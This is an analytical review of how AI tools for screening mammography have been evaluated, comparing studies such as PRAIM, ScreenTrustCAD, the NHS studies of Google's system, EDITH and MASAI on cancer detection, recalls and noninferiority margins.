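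The most worrying result was that the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD had a lower sensitivity with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues suggest that radiologists overlook cancers that the software leaves unmarked, as an earlier experiment had found. They also advise caution, because this was a subgroup analysis and radiologists may have used CAD more for difficult cases. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the study, Fenton argued that society should not invest broadly in such technologies until large studies prove that they work in practice.

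### Better software, uneven results

The designers of older software often chose in advance which image features it should look for, while newer deep learning systems learn the useful features from very large numbers of mammograms, as *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* explains. The newer systems also score the whole examination, so a clinic can limit alerts to the few most suspicious cases.

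A better tool still doesn't guarantee that radiologists will read better. Two clinics showed radiologists the marks from nearly identical versions of Transpara, an AI mammography tool, and had very different results. In Córdoba, detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the first year with AI, and the recall rate rose from 5.4% to 6.1%. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* that detection at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore went from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 and recalls from 12.3% to 12.8%, and that neither change was statistically significant.

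Both studies compared one period with an earlier one, so anything else that changed between the periods could have affected the results. Córdoba's comparison year began in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Johns Hopkins study was also too small to rule out a useful gain. With roughly 145 cancers before and 171 after, its data are compatible with anything from 17% lower to 30% higher detection.

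The benefit may also depend on who gets the advice. In an American study reported by Hall (2026) in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, general radiologists found significantly more cancers with AI and came close to the detection rate of breast specialists.

### PRAIM: advice in German double reading

PRAIM, a much larger study of AI advice, analysed data from 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended 12 sites in Germany's national screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram. If either found it suspicious, they discussed it with a senior radiologist at a consensus conference, which decided whether to recall the woman.

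For each examination, the 119 radiologists could choose between their usual viewing software and an AI-supported viewer from Vara. Some of the company's staff took part in the research. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers submitted the report through the AI viewer. The other 201,079 women formed the control group. For more than half of the AI group, only one reader used the AI.

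The viewer gave two kinds of advice. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, somewhat more than half, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a "safety net". The radiologist first read these images without help and saw an alert only after judging them normal. The alert showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The remaining examinations got neither a tag nor an alert.

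After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, which met the study's standard for noninferiority (no more than 10% higher).

More than half of the additional cancers were pre-invasive. Radiologists found 1.4 pre-invasive cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it. For invasive cancers the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that chance could explain. With AI, radiologists found more invasive cancers of the least aggressive grade and fewer of the most aggressive grade (0.6 against 0.8 per 1,000). The lower rate for the most aggressive grade may be due to chance, since the researchers examined many subgroups. But the gain was concentrated in the cancers that raise the most concern about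 overdiagnosis, and data on interval cancers will require two to three years of follow-up.

### From alert to cancer

Eisemann and colleagues counted what happened at each step of the safety net.

| Step | Examinations | Share of previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI group | 260,739 | |
| AI score high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown, because a reader had judged the images normal | 2,233 | 56% |
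| Reader accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Clinic found cancer | 204 | 38% |

In PRAIM, an alert appeared in about one examination in 117, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists using the older CAD saw several marks on an average examination, nearly all of them false. PRAIM radiologists therefore had much better reason to take an alert seriously. They saw it only after making their own judgement, so it couldn't discourage them from doing their initial search of the image.

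Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. Some of these women may have had cancer, and only follow-up can show how many.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That number is better treated as an upper limit, because under German rules one suspicious reading is enough to send a case to the consensus conference, and the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Even if all 204 were additional, they would amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, slightly less than the adjusted difference of 1.0. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the adjustment gives some examinations more weight than others. But if the other radiologist would have found many of the 204, chance, bias or some other effect of the AI must account for a good part of the difference.

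The "normal" tag carries the opposite risk, that a radiologist trusts it and overlooks a cancer. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the AI had classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The counts are small and unadjusted, and the difference is only just larger than chance would normally produce. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce needless recalls, but the unadjusted recall rate for these examinations was no lower with AI (1.2%) than without it (1.1%). They also calculated that if nobody read the tagged examinations, the 20 cancers would be missed.

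### Why voluntary use is a problem

The tag appeared in the worklist, so radiologists could see it before choosing their software. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched back to their usual software for the others. They switched because the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same software.

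As a result, the AI had classed 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal but only 53.3% in the control group. The AI group therefore probably included fewer women with cancer, which makes the AI look worse at detection than it is. Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit while still collecting data and replaced their original analysis plan.

Their new method first estimates *e*, the chance that an examination would be read with AI, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had classed it as normal. An examination read with AI then gets a weight of 1 − *e*, and one read without AI gets a weight of *e*. Suppose a pair of radiologists used AI for nine out of ten examinations that the AI had classed as normal. Each of the nine gets a weight of 0.1 and the tenth gets 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 0.9. Pairs who almost always or almost never used AI have little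 influence on the result.

The adjustment changes the picture considerably:

| Measure | AI group | Control group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2% |

Without adjustment, PRAIM would appear to show that AI found slightly more cancers but led to many more recalls. The adjusted results are more credible because radiologists differ in how readily they recall women and in how often they chose the AI viewer. The results also barely changed when Eisemann and colleagues accounted for age, breast density and screening round. As a further check, they applied the same model to a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of 0.8%, close to the zero they had hoped for.

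The adjustment can't exclude every bias, however. It doesn't distinguish among examinations that the AI didn't class as normal, although some look far more suspicious than others and radiologists may have chosen their software on that basis. There is a hint of this in the published counts: 3.7% of these examinations in the AI group scored high enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. Differences between sites, which the method handles, could explain some or all of that gap. If they don't, the AI group had slightly more women with visible cancers, and the adjusted result is too favourable to AI.

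The placebo check's confidence interval runs from −9.9% to +11.6%, so it can't rule out a bias larger than 5.7%, the lower end of the estimated gain in detection. PRAIM is good evidence that radiologists can use this kind of advice in ordinary screening and that alerts lead them to cancers they had themselves passed over. The size of the benefit is less certain than it looks from the narrow range in the headline figures, and a randomised trial would measure it better.

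### One radiologist, reading twice

AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national breast cancer screening programme, avoided the problem of choice by having the same radiologist read each mammogram first without AI and then with it. One radiologist read each image, as in the United States (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*). According to *The AI-STREAM Study*, breast radiologists read the mammograms of 24,543 women this way. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 17 additional cancers, with no significant change in recalls.

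Since the comparison uses the same women and the same radiologists, differences between groups can't explain the gain. But in the second reading, the radiologist has the AI's output and also gets another look at the image. The radiologists might have found some of the 17 cancers on a second look without AI. Radiologists may also read less carefully the first time if they know they will see the image again.

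Researchers also used this sequential design to study CAD, and one such study is a source for the estimate of a 20% gain in sensitivity that never appeared in routine practice. In a busy clinic, the AI's marks may be on the screen from the start, and a radiologist who sees no marks may search less. AI-STREAM can't measure that effect because its radiologists searched each image unaided before consulting the AI. Its result therefore supports that sequence more than it supports showing the image and the AI's marks together.

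### The extra check

The extra check takes this principle further and is the easiest role to justify, because two people finish their reading before anyone sees the AI's output. As long as those readers stay as careful as before, the AI can only add to the recalls and the cancers found, so researchers don't need to prove noninferiority or set up a control group. They can count the additional cancers directly and work out how many reviews and false alarms there were for each one.

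Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, introduced Mia, the system later used in GEMINI, at four sites of a Hungarian screening provider. They began with one senior radiologist at a single site, then ran a larger pilot in which three radiologists reviewed every flagged case. In July 2022 this review became part of routine care, with one of the three radiologists deciding each case alone. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested the same role in Germany with Transpara, sending the cases it flagged to the regular consensus conference.

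The table sets their results beside GEMINI's. A false alarm here is an additional recall that didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis.

| Study | Women | Additional reviews | Additional recalls | Additional cancers | False alarms per additional cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary, four-site pilot | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 0.7 |
| Hungary, routine use | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 3.4 |
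| Scotland (GEMINI) | 10,889 | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Germany | 15,356 | 861 | 149 | 10 | 13.9 |

Ordinary double reading, the natural baseline, caused 4.2 false alarms per cancer in Hungary during routine use and 5.6 in the German study. The additional cancers found with AI came with slightly fewer false alarms per cancer than this in Hungary, but more than twice as many in Germany. Much of the difference arose in the human review that followed the AI's reading. The German consensus conference recalled about 17% of the additional cases, whereas the Hungarian reviewers in routine use recalled 4%. In both countries, the number of false alarms per additional cancer was still far below Fenton's estimate of 157 recalls per additional cancer for CAD.

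A service can also reduce the number of extra reviews and recalls by raising the threshold. Ng and colleagues calculated that a higher threshold during routine use in Hungary would have cut reviews from 1,186 to 457 and additional recalls from 48 to 24, but would have missed one of the 11 cancers. This simulation is more trustworthy than most because every case flagged at the higher threshold had already gone to a human reviewer.

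A low number of false alarms doesn't prove that the additional cancers were worth finding. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were a type that usually grows slowly, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that this raises concerns about overdiagnosis. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type. These misses do no harm when the AI is only an extra check, because the radiologists have already flagged the women. The Hungarian team followed up for only two to nine months, which is too short to tell whether the check reduced interval cancers.

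A French study looks similar but tests something else. In France, a second radiologist already acts as an extra check, reading only the mammograms that the first one passed as normal or benign. Tourasse and colleagues ran an AI on 55,589 of these mammograms, in work discussed in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026). The mammograms came from 2015 to 2019, according to the study's registration on MedPath.

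Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, credits the AI with 183 additional recalls and the detection of 12 additional cancers. But the AI had rated one of the 12 as low risk, so the recalls probably came from the human second readers. If so, the second readings led to about 14 false alarms per additional cancer, close to the German figure for AI.

The proposal was to skip the second reading for the 76.6% of examinations that the AI rated low risk. This would remove a human check, so the guarantee that makes an extra check easy to justify would no longer hold. One of the 12 cancers would have been missed, and with so few cases, the true share missed could be anywhere from under 1% to more than a third.

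## What must be shown when AI replaces one of two readers?

Replacing a reader with an AI removes a human check from every image, so it can cause cancers to be missed as well as found. Health services are interested mainly because they are short of staff. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30% and cite a forecast of 40% by 2028. A service in that position needs to know that one reader and an AI, followed by arbitration, do no worse than two readers followed by arbitration, on both missed cancers and false alarms. It doesn't need the AI to improve screening.

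The result depends on two groups of women. The new pathway misses cancers that only the replaced reader would have flagged, but it finds cancers that only the AI flags if the arbitrators agree to recall the women.

### ScreenTrustCAD: three readers for every image

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) counted both groups on live cases at a Stockholm hospital. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and Lunit's AI system, Insight MMG, each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged an image, two radiologists discussed it at a consensus meeting and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

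| Initial readers | Women flagged | Women recalled after consensus | Cancers found | Cancers relative to two radiologists (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 (2.9%) | 250 | |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 261 | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) |
| AI only | 3,162 (5.7%) | 861 (1.5%) | 246 | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 (3.1%) | 269 | 1.08 (1.04–1.11) |

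One radiologist with AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled 73 fewer women. Five of the 11 were invasive. The number of cancers found easily met the trial's noninferiority standard, which allowed up to 15% fewer, and narrowly met the standard for superiority.

Subtracting the rows of the table from one another shows what the service would exchange by replacing the second radiologist:

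| Flagged only by | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The second radiologist (lost) | 1,030 | 160 | 8 |
| The AI (gained) | 1,898 | 87 | 19 |

The AI raised many more flags than the second radiologist, but the consensus meetings dismissed nearly all of them, so recalls fell. The AI marked the right spot in all 19 cancers that it alone flagged. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone had invasive cancer, compared with about 3% of those recalled on one radiologist's flag. The gain therefore included invasive cancers as well as pre-invasive changes.

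### "AI alone" still had two radiologists behind it

The third row of the first table describes a pathway in which an AI does the first reading and radiologists decide about one woman in 18. This pathway found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists did, with 47% fewer recalls. Two radiologists discussed each of the 3,162 women the AI flagged and dismissed 2,301 of them. The result doesn't support removing human readers altogether, because if the AI had acted alone, the hospital would have recalled all 3,162 women, almost twice as many as under double reading.

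Even as a test of that pathway, the study is flawed because the people in the consensus meetings knew what both radiologists had thought of each image. If the AI did all the first readings, they would have to judge its flags without those opinions, and might recall far more women or dismiss more cancers.

The same problem affects the main result. Suppose the AI and the second radiologist both flagged a cancer that the first radiologist missed. ScreenTrustCAD credits this cancer to the combination of first radiologist and AI, because the AI's flag would have sent it to a meeting. But the real meeting considered two flags, one of them from a human. According to AuntMinnie, the meetings recalled 38.6% of women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Without the second radiologist, this woman would have been in the second group. The new pathway led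 by 11 cancers, so it would fall behind if meetings dismissed 12 such cancers.

Dembrower and colleagues stress a bias in the opposite direction. When only the AI had flagged an image, the people at the meeting knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious, which probably made them more likely to dismiss the flag. In routine use only one colleague would have cleared the image, so they might take the AI's flag more seriously. Both effects are plausible, and the trial can't show which is larger. The trial is strong evidence that the AI detects cancers that radiologists miss, but weaker evidence about how many of those cancers a service would find once AI had replaced the second radiologist.

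### Two NHS studies of Google's system

Two British studies published together in March 2026 show how much depends on the arbitrators. Both used the same version of Google's mammography AI on stored NHS images, and both counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the screen. These include interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round three years later. Sensitivity looks low in both studies because nobody could expect a reader to see all of those cancers three years early.

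In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers among 115,973 women, while the first human reader flagged 43.7%. The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of the next-round cancers. When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, detection rose by 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, in services that arbitrate every flagged case. It rose by 20.2% in services that arbitrate only disagreements.

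These percentages count cancers that the person or the AI flagged, before arbitration. Counting them this way in effect assumes that arbitrators would recall every woman with a disputed cancer (*a* = 1 in the earlier formula). In the simulation, the person and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that two people had missed, and missed 40 that two people had flagged. Most cancers in each group were invasive or high-grade.

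Warren and colleagues added the missing arbitration step. They used data from 45,602 women from two London centres. The centres' cancer counts almost exactly match those of two of the five services in the first study, so the two studies probably share most of these women. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, and the other arbitrates every case that either reader flags. The pairs also arbitrated the cases from ordinary double reading again, so any effect of the artificial setting applied to both pathways.

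After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two people, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). Specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% with two people. The AI pathway was noninferior on both measures, but most of the gain had disappeared, and the readers had about 50% more cases to arbitrate. The following table gives the share of cancers flagged before and after arbitration.

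| When the cancer was diagnosed | Cancers | Two people: before | Two people: after | Person and AI: before | Person and AI: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the screen | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Before the next screen (interval cancers) | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screen | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

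One human reader and the AI flagged 473 women with cancer, while two human readers flagged 403. After arbitration, 356 and 347 were still flagged, which reduced the difference from 70 to nine.

Nearly all of the difference came from cancers that nobody had diagnosed at the original screen. The AI pathway sent 124 of these to arbitrators, who recalled 31, or a quarter. Double reading sent 51, of which the arbitrators recalled 21, or about two-fifths. For the cancers that the NHS had found at the time, the two pathways' final results were equal.

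A simulation can easily hide this loss, as a comparison with Denmark shows. Elhakim and colleagues tested an AI there that, on its own, flagged about the same share of interval cancers as Google's system, but they simulated the arbitration. Double reading flagged 5.3% of the interval cancers, and the simulated pathway with AI flagged 23.1%. In London, where people did the arbitration, the figures were 5.9% and 8.8%. The programmes and follow-up periods differ, but the human baselines are so similar that the difference in arbitration probably explains most of the gap.

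### Why arbitrators overruled correct flags

The London arbitrators dismissed the AI's flags for 93 women who turned out to have cancer. The NHS had found only 13 of these cancers at the original screen. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screen.

Some of these flags were right only by accident. Independent experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the women, and the AI's boxes were in the wrong place for 36 of them. An arbitrator who finds healthy tissue in the marked area and dismisses the flag has judged the evidence correctly, even if the woman later has cancer elsewhere. The AI also marked something on 7% of women without cancer, so it was bound to flag a few future patients by chance. Among women with interval cancers, it flagged 27% but marked the actual cancer in only 16%. The large gain before arbitration therefore came partly from crediting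 the AI for any flag on a woman who later had cancer.

That leaves 48 real losses. The AI marked only the cancer in 24 women, the cancer and other areas in another 20, and one of several cancers in the remaining four. False boxes were more than twice as common in the 93 overruled cases as in women with cancer generally (1.27 per case against 0.52), and they may have made the AI look unreliable or drawn attention away from the right spot.

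Earlier mammograms are another likely reason. As in GEMINI, people could compare the current images with earlier ones and dismiss findings that hadn't changed, but the AI couldn't. About 75% of the overruled cases had earlier images, compared with about 50% of all arbitrated cases in the AI pathway. But readers said the earlier images had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cases that had them, only slightly more than the 60% for all arbitrated cases with earlier images. Earlier images may have misled some readers, but this association doesn't prove it.

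The larger NHS study adds indirect support. At a woman's first screen, when there are no earlier images for comparison, the AI recalled 7.1% of women and the first reader recalled 11.8%. The AI also flagged slightly more cancers. At later screens, the AI had a higher recall rate than the first reader. Human readers seem to benefit considerably from earlier images, mostly because they can dismiss findings that haven't changed.

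The arbitrators also had little reason to trust the AI. Only one of the 22 had used such a system before. The software showed them boxes without a score, so they couldn't tell a borderline flag from a high-scoring one. Roughly one in 15 of the cases they sorted had cancer. The AI had flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and the arbitrators correctly dismissed the flags for 2,307 of them, which is why specificity held up. Telling arbitrators to accept more of the AI's flags would therefore bring back many false alarms along with the lost cancers.

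Warren and colleagues suggest giving the AI access to earlier images, showing a confidence value for each box and telling readers afterwards which of its flags were right. Another possibility is to recall women with very high scores without arbitration. Any of these might recover some of the lost cancers, but each would change the pathway, so the existing result wouldn't automatically apply.

### How strict is a 5% margin?

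Both NHS studies set their noninferiority margin at five percentage points. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, double reading had a sensitivity of 48.0%, so losing five points would mean missing about a tenth of the cancers it finds, or 36 cancers among their 45,602 women. The British government's announcement *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* puts the programme at about 2.1 million screens a year. If the London figures held everywhere, a pathway at the limit of the margin would miss about 1,700 cancers a year that double reading would have caught.

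Most of those women would get their diagnosis later, some too late for the best treatment. According to the same announcement, screening prevents around 1,300 deaths a year. If that benefit fell in proportion to the number of cancers found, which is a crude assumption, finding a tenth fewer would mean about 130 more deaths a year.

A margin is hard to judge until someone converts it into missed cancers. ScreenTrustCAD's margin is 15% of the cancers that double reading finds. For every 100,000 women screened, that allows 67 missed cancers, fewer than the 79 allowed by the NHS margin, even though the Swedish margin looks three times as lax. The Swedish margin is looser as a proportion, but it allows fewer missed cancers because Stockholm found fewer cancers per woman, partly because it also screens women in their forties.

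The reasons given for the two margins are not very convincing. Dembrower and colleagues took theirs from an earlier study in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. That shows how much individual radiologists differ, and a woman may by chance get a weak reader. But it doesn't justify accepting the same drop for every woman in a programme, especially since double reading and consensus even out many of the differences between readers. The first NHS study defends five points as stringent by the standards of earlier breast screening research, which is fair, but those standards may have been too lenient.

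Using the same margin for specificity is even harder to defend, because so few of the women screened have cancer. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used a smaller margin for specificity and recommend considering separate margins in future.

In the main result, the lower end of the confidence interval was −0.7 points, so the AI pathway would also have passed with a margin of one point. Scaled up in the same way, −0.7 points is about 230 missed cancers a year, and the best estimate of +1.2 points is about 400 additional cancers found. A service should look at that range because it is much more informative than the word "noninferior".

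The margin matters more in small studies and small groups. Halving the margin requires about four times as many cancers, because the width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The study by Warren and colleagues included 723 cancers, but only 35 were in women X-rayed on Siemens machines. The AI pathway's sensitivity there was 5.7 percentage points lower than double reading's, with a confidence interval from −14.3 to 0. Siemens machines make up about 16% of those in the NHS programme but supplied only 0.9% of the images used to train the AI. The deficit could be due to chance. In the first study, which included a service that used only Siemens machines, the AI performed about equally well across manufacturers. Still, a centre with Siemens machines can't rely on the overall average.

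### Which reader leaves?

The Danish simulation *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* shows that a statistically clear loss of sensitivity can still fall within a five-point margin. It covers 249,402 examinations and uses the Lunit system from ScreenTrustCAD, with the threshold set to match the average first reader's specificity. When the AI replaced the first reader, screening found 6.09 cancers per 1,000 women, against 6.03 for double reading, with no evidence of a difference in accuracy. When it replaced the second reader, the rate fell to 5.91 and sensitivity dropped by 1.58 points, or roughly 30 cancers. A drop that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

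The difference arose because the second readers were more experienced. A noninferiority result therefore applies only to the kind of reader the AI replaced. The Danish researchers point out that earlier simulations hadn't reported how experienced their readers were.

At the Stockholm hospital, radiologists took the next unread examination, with no rule about who read first, so ScreenTrustCAD tested replacing a roughly average reader. In four of the five services in the first NHS study, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. That opinion may have influenced the second reader's judgement, so replacing the second reader with an AI that reads independently could be more valuable there than in Stockholm or Denmark.

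The Danish loss is probably avoidable. The simulation assumed that a service would remove its second readers and keep the less experienced first readers, but managers could assign the experienced readers to the remaining human reading instead. They could also choose a lower threshold for the AI when it replaces a stronger reader. However, the researchers chose the AI's threshold using the same women on whom they tested it, which tends to overstate its performance.

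### EDITH

A randomised trial under way in England should provide better evidence. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a £10 million programme launched in November 2026, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres.

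Each clinic day at a centre is randomly assigned to one of three pathways. In the control group, two people read every image. In the second group, AI replaces the second reader. The third group uses allocation triage, and very high scores always go to arbitration. In all three groups, at least one person reads every image and people arbitrate disagreements. Each centre is also randomly assigned one AI product and runs all three pathways with the same staff and machines.

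In EDITH, if the AI can't read a woman's images, for example because she has breast implants, two people read them, and the analysis still counts her in her assigned group. The result will therefore cover everyone who attends. Warren and colleagues had to exclude nearly 9% of the women in their study for such reasons.

The trial's two main outcomes are recalls and cancer detection. An AI pathway passes on recalls if it adds no more than 2 per 1,000 women, a limit the researchers set after consulting patient and public representatives. This limit is about 25 times as strict as the five-point specificity margin in the NHS studies. The trial tests for superiority on cancer detection, and the researchers consider detecting at least 1 more cancer per 1,000 women meaningful.

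The detection target may be too ambitious for an AI second reader. The researchers took it from MASAI, the Swedish trial of allocation triage, in which radiologists could also see the AI's marks. The evidence on second readers suggests a much smaller gain: 0.2 per 1,000 women in both ScreenTrustCAD (11 additional cancers) and Warren and colleagues' experiment (nine). With 220,000 women in each group and around 8 cancers per 1,000, the confidence interval will extend roughly 0.5 per 1,000 on either side of the result, or a little more because women screened on the same day aren't fully independent. The registration also states the hypothesis to be rejected as a difference of less than 1 per 1,000. Taken literally, this would require the AI pathway to find about 1.5 more cancers per 1,000 than double reading, a gain of nearly a fifth.

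An AI second reader could therefore miss the target and still be good enough to use. If EDITH found a gain of 0.2 per 1,000, the confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to +0.7. That would rule out a loss of more than about 4% of cancers, a much tighter limit than either ScreenTrustCAD or the NHS studies set. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on Cambridge University's announcement, states that the NHS will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method. That is a noninferiority standard, but the registration doesn't give a margin for detection. It would be better for the researchers to set one before they see the results, because few people would be convinced by a margin chosen afterwards.

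EDITH can answer several questions that the earlier studies left open. Its arbitrators will decide real cases, and they will have no second radiologist's opinion when AI has taken that role. The researchers will record how often cases go to arbitration and how readers behave with different products and thresholds. The trial itself will compare the products imprecisely because only 30 or so centres are shared among several of them. The researchers therefore also plan to run the products on stored mammograms from the trial to see which works best with each make of X-ray machine.

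The results on interval cancers will come last, after the main analysis at the end of the trial. Recruitment is due to finish in November 2028, and the final analysis needs either a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up, so it can't be complete before late 2031. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, welcomed the trial but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Services may therefore have to decide whether to replace a reader based on cancer detection and recall rates, years before they know whether women screened by one person and an AI have more interval cancers.

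## What must be shown when AI decides how many people look?

In allocation triage, the AI gives most women's images a low score, and one person reads them instead of two. The evaluation must show that one reader misses no more cancers in these images than two did. Missed cancers are discovered only later, often as interval cancers. Counting the cancers found at screening isn't enough, because triage could find more slow-growing cancers among the high scores while missing more of the dangerous ones among the low scores.

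*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study of stored images, found that the tenth of examinations with the highest AI scores contained 93% of the cancers that readers had found at screening, but only 38% of the interval cancers. If only that tenth had a second reader, the cancers put at risk would be the 7% that readers found despite a lower score. In a programme that finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that is 0.35 per 1,000, and the remaining reader should still catch most of them. Most interval cancers would also arise among women with one reader, but two readers had already missed those cancers, so removing one reader wouldn't lose them.

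### How MASAI worked

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The hospital's image archive randomly assigned each woman after her X-rays, so the assignment couldn't affect who attended or how staff took the images. The trial had no exclusion criteria, and only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out.

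Transpara scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the images and whether they could see the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The table includes results for roughly the first 40,000 women in this group.

| AI score | Readers | AI marks available | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
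| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists knew the score of every examination. Where marks were available, they read the images first without the marks and then with them. They were instructed to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, and readers could send difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

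The scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7% of the women in the AI group scored 10, so 92% of the group had a single reader. The women with a single reader had 36 of the 244 cancers found in the group, and for 30 of those 36 the reader could also consult the AI's marks.

### Three reports

The first report, in 2023, was a safety check on about 80,000 women. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been as low as 3 cancers per 1,000, compared with the 5 they expected from ordinary screening. That limit was lax, since screening with AI could have found over a third fewer cancers than expected and still passed. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 1.0 to 1.5, so a loss of detection was unlikely, but the gain narrowly missed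 statistical significance.

The second report, in 2025, covered all the women. Lund University's *AI-supported breast cancer screening* reports 338 cancers found with AI and 262 without, an increase of 29%, with only seven more false alarms. By the usual approximation, the confidence interval for the increase runs from about 9% to 51%, so chance is a poor explanation.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) is the trial's final report and gives its main outcome, the interval cancer rate after two years. The raw counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

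| Measure | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Noninferior, but not proved better

The noninferiority margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. Lång and colleagues say they considered both interval cancers and reading workload when setting it. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI pathway passed because the upper limit was below 1.20, but by the usual approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed that limit past 1.20.

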